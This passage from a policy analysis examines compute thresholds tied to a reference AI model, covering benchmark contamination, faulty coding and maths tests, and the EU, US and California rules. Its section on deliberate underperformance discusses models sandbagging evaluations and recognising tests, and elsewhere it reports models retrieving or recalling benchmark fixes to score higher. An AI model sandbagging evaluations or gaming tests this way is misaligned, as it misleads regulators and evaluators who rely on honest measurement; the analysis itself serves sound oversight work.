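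Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of inflation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. They doubt that Mistral took special care with the training data for that model alone. If they are right, leaks are especially harmful to a threshold tied to a reference model. A weaker model trained with less compute could gain several points from a leak and appear to match R, which was chosen for its capability and would gain little.

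Inflation did not account for all the apparent efficiency of small models, however. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. R's score can also be reliable even if R was trained on benchmark data. According to Prandi and colleagues, OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4's training included data from GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, MATH. A regulator using GPT-4 as R would have had reason to distrust its score, yet the GPT models did about as well on the new problems as on GSM8K.

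New questions in the same style can't detect training aimed at that style, because such training raises scores on both the old and new questions. *ConStat* (2024) instead looks for scores that are higher than a model's other results suggest. Even for a fairly large model, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, it estimated that 12.6 of the 64.7 points on ARC, a school science test, were inflation, with a lower bound of 7.6.

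Methods for estimating how much contamination inflates scores can disagree widely. *DCR* (2025) estimated how contaminated Qwen2.5-7B was on GSM8K and cut its score from 59.5% to 38.0%. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models altered versions of the questions and counted reasoning errors. Compared with the original questions, the error rate rose by only about 1 point for Qwen2.5-7B and by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, and it fell by 2 points for two other models. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, *DCR*'s 21.5-point correction is equivalent to a factor of about 140 in compute, and a 1-point correction to a factor of 1.3. The studies measured different things, but a regulator would do better to test models on new questions than to apply an estimated discount to old scores.

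### Faulty programming tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that each ask a model to fix a real bug reported in one of 12 open-source projects. A program tests the fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

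In most of the faulty problems, the test could reject a correct fix. Some tests required a particular detail, such as the name of a function, that wasn't in the bug report. Others checked for features nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI selected problems that models tended to fail, 59.4% is not the rate for the whole set. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty, and a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%.

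Leaks also raise scores more when questions are faulty, because a model that remembers the original fix can meet a requirement the question doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on release notes that described the missing detail. If it solved all 31 from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is equivalent to using about four times the compute.

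OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each model could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem text. This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to their scores. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test. Epoch AI, which once considered the error rate relatively low, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

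Automatic marking can also be too generous. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes for 95 of the 500 problems. The fixes had all passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected many of them. This would distort a match if the new model wrote more of these unusable fixes than R did.

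OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the tasks broken and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. An individual's audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% unsolvable. Overly strict tests lower scores by failing good solutions, while incomplete tests raise them by passing bad ones. The engineers chose incomplete testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

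The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro nevertheless rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some broken tasks are easy to pass, and some models had found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

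Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports a study by Cursor, which makes programming tools. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The account is second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, although that model's score fell by a similar amount. At the two invented slopes, the 14.1-point drop is equivalent to 26 or 5 times the compute. Testers can prevent this kind of leak by controlling what a model can look up during a test, which is much easier than removing something from its memory.

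### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that can take a researcher hours or days to solve. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. Earlier human reviews had suggested that only about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, but an AI-assisted review found far more.

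Scores rose for every model, but the ranking stayed about the same. This suggests that most of the errors had marked correct answers as wrong, and that they had affected the models fairly evenly. Faulty questions therefore do less damage to a comparison than to an absolute score, provided both models take the same version of the test. (They can still make the gap between two models look smaller than it is.)

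Comparing scores from different versions of a test can reverse the result. On the hardest problems, Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scores about 35.4% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one, while Claude Opus 4.8 scores 56.1% on the new one. If GPT-5.5 were R and the regulator used its old score, Claude Opus 4.8 would appear to lead by nearly 21 points, when it trails by 16 on the corrected problems. Both gaps are rough because the set has only 43 problems, but the error is large enough to make a model that clearly falls short of R appear to match it.

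### Deliberate underperformance

Developers normally want high scores because high scores help sell a model. A threshold tied to a reference model gives some developers a reason to want low ones. Suppose the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a developer has matched R with 3.3 × 10^25. If the regulator discovers the match, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^25 and the developer comes under the law. If the model scores a few points below its true ability, the threshold stays where it is until another developer's model matches R with less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

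Heim and Koessler warn that companies could design a model to do badly on tests while keeping the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Companies could also choose which evaluations to run. Commercial pressure provides some protection, since a developer can't easily advertise one coding score to customers and give the regulator a much lower one. But companies don't compete for customers on their models' knowledge of weapons, so this protection is weakest for dangerous-capability evaluations.

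A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. To do so only on tests, it would have to recognise that it was being tested and tend to do worse as a result. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 showed such recognition when it noted in its reasoning that hidden tests would check its answer to a problem. It used this to try to pass, so the example is not evidence of underperformance, and one transcript can't show how often models recognise tests. Heim and Koessler consider strategic underperformance by deceptive models possible and cite 2024 research on it.

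Questions that a model can't have seen protect against inflated scores, so a high score on them is good evidence of ability. They don't prevent deliberate underperformance, so a low score is much weaker evidence of inability. If a regulator fixes only contamination, the remaining errors will tend to keep the threshold too high.

The regulator can reduce deliberate underperformance by running the tests itself, penalising developers that submit misleading results, and comparing test scores with how well the model does in ordinary use. It can also use tasks that resemble ordinary work, so that the model is less likely to recognise the test. A large, unexplained gap between a model's test scores and its everyday performance would justify further testing before the regulator accepts the low score, but it shouldn't count as proof that the model matches the reference model.

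### What new and private questions cost

Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 draft problems and kept 1,205. Each draft went through three layers of review, including one in which a second person solved it without seeing the answer. The researchers then discarded more problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K. At the same survival rate and with a 5-point margin, a regulator would have to write about 1,400 questions to get the 800 it needs to confirm that a model exactly as good as R matches it. For a model 3 points weaker than R, the regulator would have to write about 9,100 questions to get the 5,200 it needs.

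Those figures are for school arithmetic. Experts have to write and check questions for strong models, and FrontierMath's experts still missed many errors. OpenAI describes privately written tests as "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". A cheaper method is to generate variants of a question automatically by changing its numbers, but the variants cover only a small part of the subject and help any model that has learned the pattern.

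The regulator could save money by using new questions only for the final check. It already needs an unused set to confirm that the model that appears to match the reference with the least compute didn't pass by luck. If those questions have also never appeared in public, the same check will expose most leaks. Some of the questions should use an unfamiliar format, so that practice on the usual format gives less of an advantage.

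A company whose models take a test may have access to its unpublished questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of it, with what Digital Applied describes as a verbal agreement not to train on it. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know the details of this arrangement, and that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI now withholds 20 of the hardest problems from OpenAI. Each answer on those 20 changes the score by 5 percentage points, so they can reveal only a very large advantage from access to the other problems.

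Testing a closed model can also expose the questions, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on questions received this way, but withheld a few in case of a leak. A regulator could require developers to run the test on machines the regulator controls, or forbid them to keep the questions. Otherwise, the regulator should treat a question set as public after it has been used to test a closed model, and pay for a new set next time.

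### Running both models on the same new test

New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so R's recorded score can't be compared with the new model's. The regulator has to run both models on the same new questions, which also stops most faulty questions from favouring either one.

The regulator therefore needs continued access to a working copy of R, and has to consider this when choosing the reference model. Saved answers are not enough if a test question turns out to be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a January 2026 correction of errors in two problems. In one, only the marking program was wrong, so Epoch AI could mark the saved answers again. In the other, the question was wrong, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10%. It could not have done this for a model that was no longer available.

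### Checking the result against held-out loss

Held-out loss gives the regulator an independent check on basket scores. In a first-pass ranking of possible regulatory measures, Heim and Koessler rate the difficulty of circumvention as high for loss and low to medium for capability evaluations. If a small model matches R on the basket but predicts new text much worse than R does, its score may be inflated. If a model predicts text better than R but scores far below it on the basket, it may be underperforming deliberately, or the testers may have prompted it badly.

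The check detects only large errors. Judging by Huang and colleagues' results, two models with the same loss typically differ by about 4.4 points in benchmark scores. An inflation of 3 points, enough to halve the threshold in the example, would be hidden by that variation, while 12 points would probably stand out. Better post-training can also raise benchmark scores without improving text prediction, so a mismatch between the two may reflect a real gain. The regulator should treat a mismatch as a reason to run more tests, not to reject a match.

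## Choosing the reference model

A regulator that ties a compute threshold to a reference model, R, can choose R in three ways:

1. A frozen reference is one named model in one saved version, such as GPT-4o as it stood on a particular day.
2. A moving reference is whichever models are the most advanced at the time.
3. A hypothetical reference is a model that need not exist, such as the best one a developer could have trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

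### Falling and rising thresholds

If the reference model is frozen, the threshold falls as methods improve, following T(t) = T(0) / g^t, where g is the factor by which training efficiency grows each year. The threshold usually rises if the reference is updated to track the leading models. If the leading developers use the best methods of their time, nobody can match their models with less compute than they used. The threshold then equals the leaders' training compute, so T(t) = T(0) × c^t, where c is the factor by which that compute grows each year. Efficiency gains don't appear in this formula because the leaders benefit from them too.

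The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts c at about 5 for the models that use the most compute. The table uses that figure and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

| Years | Frozen reference | Moving reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 225 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3,375 |

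Benchmark scores give a similar rate for the moving reference. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models gain about 0.55 units of ability a year on their scale. At their average slope of 0.168, that gain would take e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times as much compute, if methods did not improve. Their central estimate is that methods become six times as efficient each year, so the best models would need only about 4.4 times as much compute each year.

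In practice, a moving reference changes at intervals. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update theirs every six months. If the regulator kept recalculating the least compute needed to match R between updates, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 5.8 × 10^25 over six months, then jump to 2.2 × 10^26 when R changed. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt in January, covered in June and exempt again in July. The regulator could avoid this by recalculating the compute only when R changes.

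The kind of reference also determines how many models a regulator has to supervise. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. They forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP, up from about 30 in April 2025, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 FLOP. They also forecast that a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

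That stability depends on the assumption that compute will continue to be spread across model sizes as it was before. Kumar and Manning also warn that their data set leaves out many smaller models, so their forecasts for fixed thresholds are more likely to be too low than too high. They made no forecast for a falling threshold, but one that started at 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 and fell threefold each year would be below 10^25 by the end of 2028. It would therefore cover more models than the 103 to 306 forecast for a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

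A moving reference keeps the regulator's workload manageable because the law stops covering older capabilities. A model that was among the most advanced in 2026 can still do the same things in 2028, but the law would no longer cover a new model that only matches it. If one company released a much stronger model, its rivals' duties could also end, even though their own models hadn't changed.

### How to read Article 3(64)

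The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities ...". The definition requires capabilities to at least match a reference, but it doesn't specify a date, test or margin.

Heim and Koessler argue that the reference model changes over time. They reason that if the drafters had meant the most advanced models on a particular day, such as the day the Act entered into force, they would have named the day for legal certainty. On this reading, the Commission would have to keep updating the 10^25 FLOP threshold as the leading models advance. Article 51(3) supports this reading because it requires amendments that keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Hobbhahn and colleagues also assume that the reference changes. They accept that some models may lose their high-impact status when the bar rises, and call lowering the bar counter-intuitive because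 capabilities keep improving.

There is a case for the opposite reading too:

- The Act's recitals state that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". If so, a model doesn't become safer because someone else builds a better one.
- Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold. Such improvements reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, whereas the compute needed to match the current leaders depends mainly on how much the leaders use.
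- A moving reference gives companies less legal certainty. A company planning a training run that takes months can't know which models will be the most advanced when it finishes.

None of these is decisive. Algorithmic improvements can also matter with a moving reference, for instance if the leaders start to advance through better methods without more compute. "Most advanced" is a relative term, and "state of the art" normally means the current state. Heim and Koessler therefore seem to have the better reading of the text, although a frozen reference would more closely fit the stated reason for regulating these models.

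Bertuzzi noted in April 2026 that the European threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. If leading models' compute grew fivefold each year, a moving reference would have raised the threshold from 10^25 to about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP over that period. If efficiency tripled each year, a frozen reference would have lowered it to about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The resulting thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 900, and the Commission has followed neither approach.

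A regulator that adopts the moving reading still has to decide how many models count as "the most advanced". Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of ability of one another. At their average slope, matching the best of the ten would take about 3.3 times as much compute as matching the tenth.

### An open-weight reference in the US Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the US government wrote a moving reference into an export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the unpublished weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. The requirement applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

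An exemption raised that threshold when open-weight models became good enough. It covered any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks," as the most advanced published model. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the number needed to match that published model, whichever was higher.

Suppose the best open-weight model improves until matching it takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations then needs no licence. If better methods later cut that requirement to 1.5 × 10^26, the closed model needs a licence again, unless a stronger open-weight model has appeared. The exemption probably changed nothing at first, because the Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

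The Bureau reasoned that anyone can download the best open-weight model, so nobody has a reason to steal the weights of a weaker closed one. The reference therefore marked a level below which control was pointless. In a threshold meant to track danger, R instead marks the level at which oversight should begin.

The rule also used F to set a limit for developers who train a published model further. They stayed exempt if the extra training took no more than the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations and 25% of F. With F at 3 × 10^26, this limit would have risen to 7.5 × 10^25 operations, so an error in F would have affected both limits.

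The Bureau's introduction to the rule, unlike the legal note, describes the exemption as covering closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open-weight model. Suppose F is 1.5 × 10^26 and a company inefficiently uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model weaker than the best open-weight one. That model would be exempt under the introduction's description but not under the note.

The description of the exemption also named no benchmarks, weights or margin. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to judge which open-weight model was the most powerful. An exporter could classify its own model or ask the Bureau to do so. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as defunct. The rule is a useful example of drafting but provides little evidence of whether the agencies could have produced a reliable figure for F.

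### References that nobody has built

A hypothetical reference model avoids naming a company's product, and a draft of California's SB 1047 used one. By definition, the model's training compute is known and it can't be withdrawn. But nobody can test it, so the regulator has to estimate how capable it would have been.

For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, that means extrapolating. Heim and Koessler wrote that no developer had officially reported a model of that size as of July 2024, and Kumar and Manning counted about two in April 2025. Suppose the best-documented model of 2024 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and has an ability of 1.80 on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues use. At their average slope, 2.5 times as much compute would bring it to about 1.95. With slopes of 0.12 and 0.22, the estimates would be 1.91 and 2.00. This difference alone would change the threshold by a factor of about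 1.7. (The model and the two alternative slopes are invented.)

The law would also have to specify whose methods the hypothetical developer used. If the best laboratory of 2024 was twice as efficient as a typical one, it could have matched a typical laboratory's 10^26 FLOP model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A reference based on the typical laboratory would therefore start with a threshold half as high as a reference based on the best one.

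Dividing 10^26 by a published rate of efficiency gains, instead of running the tests, would require little work and give a predictable threshold, but that threshold would depend entirely on the chosen rate.

### What makes a good reference

Above all, a regulator needs a reason to think that R's capabilities matter for risk. Heim and Koessler write that a regulator who sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP should have concluded that systems like ChatGPT, with all their later improvements, need oversight. A regulator who chose 10^26 in 2024 should have believed that no existing model was worrying. The second regulator then had no suitable model to use as R, and would have done better to wait for the first models above the threshold, evaluate them, and choose R from those that proved dangerous.

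R's training compute should be known because it sets the threshold's starting value. If an outside estimate of it is three times too high, the first threshold will be too. This error disappears once another model with known compute matches R, so it matters less than an error in measuring R's capability, which affects every later threshold.

R's developer should also have trained it efficiently. If R took twice as much compute as necessary, the threshold could halve as soon as a careful competitor matched R, even if methods hadn't improved. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the regulator can't foresee this on the day R comes out, so it would do better to wait several months before fixing the starting value.

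An unusual capability profile is also a problem. For example, if R is much better at coding than other models of similar general ability, few models will match it in every domain, and the threshold will stay high. A regulator can reduce this problem by choosing three models of similar ability from different companies and using their median score in each domain. That would also make the standard less dependent on any one company's cooperation.

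As with Mythos Preview, a product name is not specific enough to identify R, because versions with the same name can differ greatly. In the estimates by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and the October version 1.97, a difference that corresponds to about 2.6 times as much training compute. Their table also lists several models at a particular reasoning setting, such as "GPT-5-high". The law should identify R by its saved file and settings.

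Finally, the regulator needs lasting access to R. Here the two kinds of real model have different strengths:

| | Leading closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Often secret, unless the law requires disclosure | Often possible to estimate from published details |
| Fixed version | Requires the developer's help | Anyone can save a copy |
| Checks by outsiders | Only with permission | Anyone can rerun the tests |
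| Evidence about risk | Can include the most dangerous capabilities available | Usually limited to somewhat older capabilities |

An open-weight reference would let a company test its own model against R before release, so the company would have fewer surprises. Open weights would also make it easier to train a model that falls just short of R on the official tests.

The Bureau's argument about theft raises a more basic problem with an open-weight reference. If anyone can download R, strict security for a new model that merely matches it gives little protection. Other duties, such as reporting serious incidents, could still be useful because a new model may reach far more users than R did. A regulator that cares mostly about theft could set the threshold above R, for instance at R's score plus 8 points. R would then help keep the measurements consistent, but regulation would start at a higher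 level.

### When the reference model is withdrawn

Developers retire models because it costs money to keep old ones running. A law that relies on a closed R should therefore require the developer to deposit a working copy with the regulator on the day R becomes the reference. The deposit should include the finished model, a version with refusals off, the tokenizer, the software and the tools. It should also include the base model, because a held-out loss test needs it.

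Even a saved model can behave differently on new chips or with updated software. The regulator could check for this by running R on the same test every year. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up has changed.

The deposit also has to be secure. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that stolen weights can be copied and sent anywhere instantly, and a regulator's archive of dangerous models would be an obvious target. The developer could instead keep the model under seal at its site, with a legal duty to run it on request, which would avoid creating a second copy. But the regulator would depend on the company staying in business and cooperating.

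If R is about to become unavailable, the regulator can name a successor without changing the standard. Suppose R scores 80% on 5,000 questions and its successor, S, scores 84%. The bar then becomes S's score minus 4 points. If the two results are independent, the 90% interval for the gap is about 2.7 to 5.3 points, so the switch adds some uncertainty but does not systematically lower the bar.

However, the 4-point gap applies only to that test. S might lead R by 10 points on a new coding test, and nobody could measure that lead without access to R. The regulator should therefore measure the gap in every domain while R is still available, and choose a successor with a capability profile similar to R's.

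### How fast a frozen reference lowers the threshold

The International AI Safety Report 2026, citing a 2024 study, says efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the factor at about 3, citing a 2024 study of held-out loss by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. That study's main estimate amounts to a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The safety report's range is so similar that it probably comes from the same study. If so, both figures rest on one source, whose data end in 2023.

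Ho, Denain and colleagues later estimated a sixfold rate from benchmarks, which they describe as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Their direct comparisons of newer models with older ones ranged widely around a median of about tenfold, and the table's rates of 16 and 60 are illustrative values from within that range. The costs use Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

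| Yearly gain | Threshold after two years | Cost of reaching it | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | $18 million | 40 months |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.8 million | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million | 15 months |
| 10 | 10^24 | $700,000 | 12 months |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $270,000 | 10 months |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | $19,000 | 7 months |

At a threefold rate, the law would still apply mainly to well-funded companies after two years. At a sixtyfold rate, a university group could by then afford to cross the threshold, which would be below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission's guidelines use to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

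### Why catching up looks faster than advancing

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. One approach fits a trend through many models and estimates how much training methods improve each year. The other starts with a particular model and identifies the first later model that matches it with less compute. The rate from the second approach, called the catch-up rate, is likely to be higher for several reasons.

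The first company to reach a new level of capability is usually trying to build the best model it can, not to reach that level efficiently. Followers know that the level is reachable and can copy published methods. They can also train on the leader's outputs, whereas the leader had no stronger model to learn from. Anyone measuring the catch-up rate also picks the most efficient of many followers, whose score may have benefited from leaked test questions or luck.

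Suppose the leader used 10^26 FLOP, twice as much as it needed. Over the next year, methods become three times as efficient, and a follower saves another factor of three by training on the leader's outputs. The follower matches the leader with

10^26 / (2 × 3 × 3) ≈ 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The catch-up rate in the first year is 18-fold, although methods became only three times as efficient. In the second year, the follower has no more of the leader's waste to avoid and nothing more to gain from the leader's outputs. If methods again become three times as efficient, the minimum compute needed falls to about 1.9 × 10^24. A regulator that had written the 18-fold rate into law would have set the threshold at 3.1 × 10^23, which is six times too low.

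A threshold tied to a frozen R falls at the catch-up rate, because it depends on the least compute needed to match one existing model. The usual threefold figure may therefore understate how fast the threshold would fall, especially in the first year. Excluding models that learned from a stronger teacher, or choosing an efficiently trained R, would bring the rate closer to the rate at which methods improve.

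The rate of progress may also depend on model size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a better balance of model size and data saves more compute in large models than in small ones. If many improvements work this way, progress will be slower for small models, and the threshold will fall more slowly as it gets lower. For example, if the yearly gain is threefold above 10^25 FLOP and twofold below it, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would fall to about 5.3 × 10^24 after three years, compared with 3.7 × 10^24 at a constant threefold rate.

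Progress could also speed up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that improving algorithms is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may be able to take over relatively early. If they do, a rate measured in 2023 could be far too low.

Lowering the threshold only when a real model has matched R would be safer than writing any rate into law. To limit the effect of a single surprising result, the regulator could also cap each reduction at a factor of three, unless a second developer has matched R with a similar amount of compute.

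## Whether the design becomes capability-based regulation

A threshold tied to a reference model depends on tests of what models can do. A critic could object that it is therefore capability-based regulation with an unnecessary number attached. The objection has three premises:

1. The threshold exists to catch models as capable as R.
2. A regulator that can set the threshold can also test whether a given model matches R.
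3. The law should cover every model that matches R, however little compute it took.

If all three are true, the regulator could simply test each model and ignore compute.

A regulator can use a match test in two ways. In calibration use, it tests some models to set the compute number that applies to everyone. In classification use, it tests each model to decide whether to regulate that model. A threshold tied to R relies on calibration use, and the objection is in effect that it should switch to classification use.

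### Whether the premises hold

The first premise leaves out timing. With a compute threshold, the developer and the regulator know before training starts that a model needs attention, and some duties are useful only if they begin then. Security is an example, because a thief could copy a model before anyone has run a match test on it. Developers can try to predict the test result, but Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts highly unreliable. Suppose a developer expects its model to finish 3 points below the cut-off for a match, and the errors in such forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 points. The model then has a 23% chance of finishing above the cut-off, and the developer will find out only after paying for the training.

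The second premise is fairly plausible for benchmarks. Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' cost guideline, running all six tests in their basket would cost at most about $6,000 per model, which is very little for a company that has spent millions on training. The premise is much less plausible for dangerous-capability evaluations, which can take hundreds of attempts per model. Classification requires running these evaluations on every model that might match R, not just on the few needed for calibration.

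Classification also gives more developers a reason to do badly on the test, because any developer whose model is close to R could escape regulation with a low score. With calibration, a developer above the threshold is regulated for its compute alone, so only developers below the threshold have a reason to score low.

Supporters of the design can hardly reject the third premise, because it is their reason for lowering the threshold. But accepting it doesn't commit them to testing every model. Countries set a voting age because they think most people are mature enough by then, and they don't test each 17-year-old's maturity. For driving, they usually require a test as well as a minimum age, because age is a poor guide to driving skill and bad drivers can kill people.

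The objection is correct that capability is the real standard, but it doesn't show that the compute threshold is useless. The threshold does misclassify some models, and those errors are the best argument for adding a direct test of capability.

### Two laboratories that the threshold gets wrong

Suppose the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. One laboratory has a secret training method and matches R with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Another uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and gets a model much weaker than R.

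With calibration, the first laboratory's model is exempt. If the regulator discovers the match, it can lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24, but the lower threshold also applies to companies that don't know the secret method and would get far weaker models from the same compute. If the regulator ignores secret methods when it sets the threshold, the one laboratory that has such a method stays exempt.

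The wasteful laboratory has to comply even though its model is weak. Less extreme cases would be common, because the most efficient developer determines the threshold. A company that needs twice as much compute as that developer to match R would come under the law at half the compute it needs.

Classification is correct for both finished models, provided somebody tests them. But the first laboratory has no reason to volunteer for a test, and without a compute number the regulator has no obvious way to know which models to test.

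| | Calibration use | Classification use |
|---|---|---|
| Secret method, model matches R | Exempt unless the regulator finds it and lowers the threshold | Covered once tested |
| Wasteful training, weak model | Covered | Exempt once tested |
| What a developer knows before training | Its planned compute, and so whether it is covered | Only a forecast of the result |
| What the regulator has to test | R and a few efficient models | Every model that might match R |

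A law can combine a compute threshold with a capability test. The threshold would determine which developers have to notify the regulator, secure their models and have them tested. Developers whose models turn out to be weak could then drop most of the duties. The regulator would also need the power to test a model below the threshold if it seemed unusually capable. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 had parts of this combination, and the EU's AI Act has more of it.

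### The similar-performance clause in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), on 7 February 2024. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on benchmarks commonly used for the best models. Industry best practice and standards organisations would determine what counted as similar. To prevent gaming, the bill also covered any model that fell short on a specific benchmark but had similar general capability.

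This was close to classification use, but it relied on an expected match, because developers had to work out their duties before training.

The wording changed within weeks. The March version, and the April version printed as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if its training compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Adding "or greater" meant that a low-compute model could no longer escape coverage by being clearly better than the reference model.

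The new wording also moved the bill towards calibration, because coverage now depended on how much compute would be enough to match R. But it didn't specify whose methods to assume. The laboratory with the secret method could reasonably expect to match R with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while anyone using ordinary methods could not. The bill therefore covered that laboratory only if the test used the developer's own knowledge rather than the industry's general knowledge.

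Supporters wanted the law to keep up with more efficient training. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, says the clause responded to concerns that a threshold of 10^26 would soon be inadequate. The clause was meant to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Wiener argued that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 FLOP and already showed warning signs. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, arguing that systems "beyond a certain level of capability" can endanger the public.

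A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the definition gave "little to no certainty" about what it meant in practice. The coalition also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and argued that small models can be more dangerous than large ones. The complaint about certainty was the strongest of these objections. The prediction of obsolescence is a good objection to a fixed threshold of 10^26, but the similar-performance clause was meant to prevent obsolescence. The point about small models applies to any law based on compute or general benchmarks.

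The committee partly agreed with the critics. In its analysis, it criticised the definition for "a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks were in common use. Wiener promised to make the definition clearer. The clause also set no margin for what counted as "similar", so two developers could have read the word very differently.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, also objected to the "undefined benchmarks", according to *THE Journal*'s "California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments" (2024). It suspected that the bill was meant to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. The bill didn't ban models above that level, but it required developers to be able to shut down a covered model, which they can't do once others have downloaded it. Amendments in June limited that duty to copies the developer controls. The similar-performance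 clause was also gone by then, about two months before *THE Journal* published the objection.

Supporters also described the clause's reach inaccurately. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said the covered models, including those with "similar capabilities", cost over $100 million to train. But the clause was also meant to cover models that reached the same performance with less compute, and one that used a tenth of the compute would have cost about $10 million.

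### The exemption for weaker models

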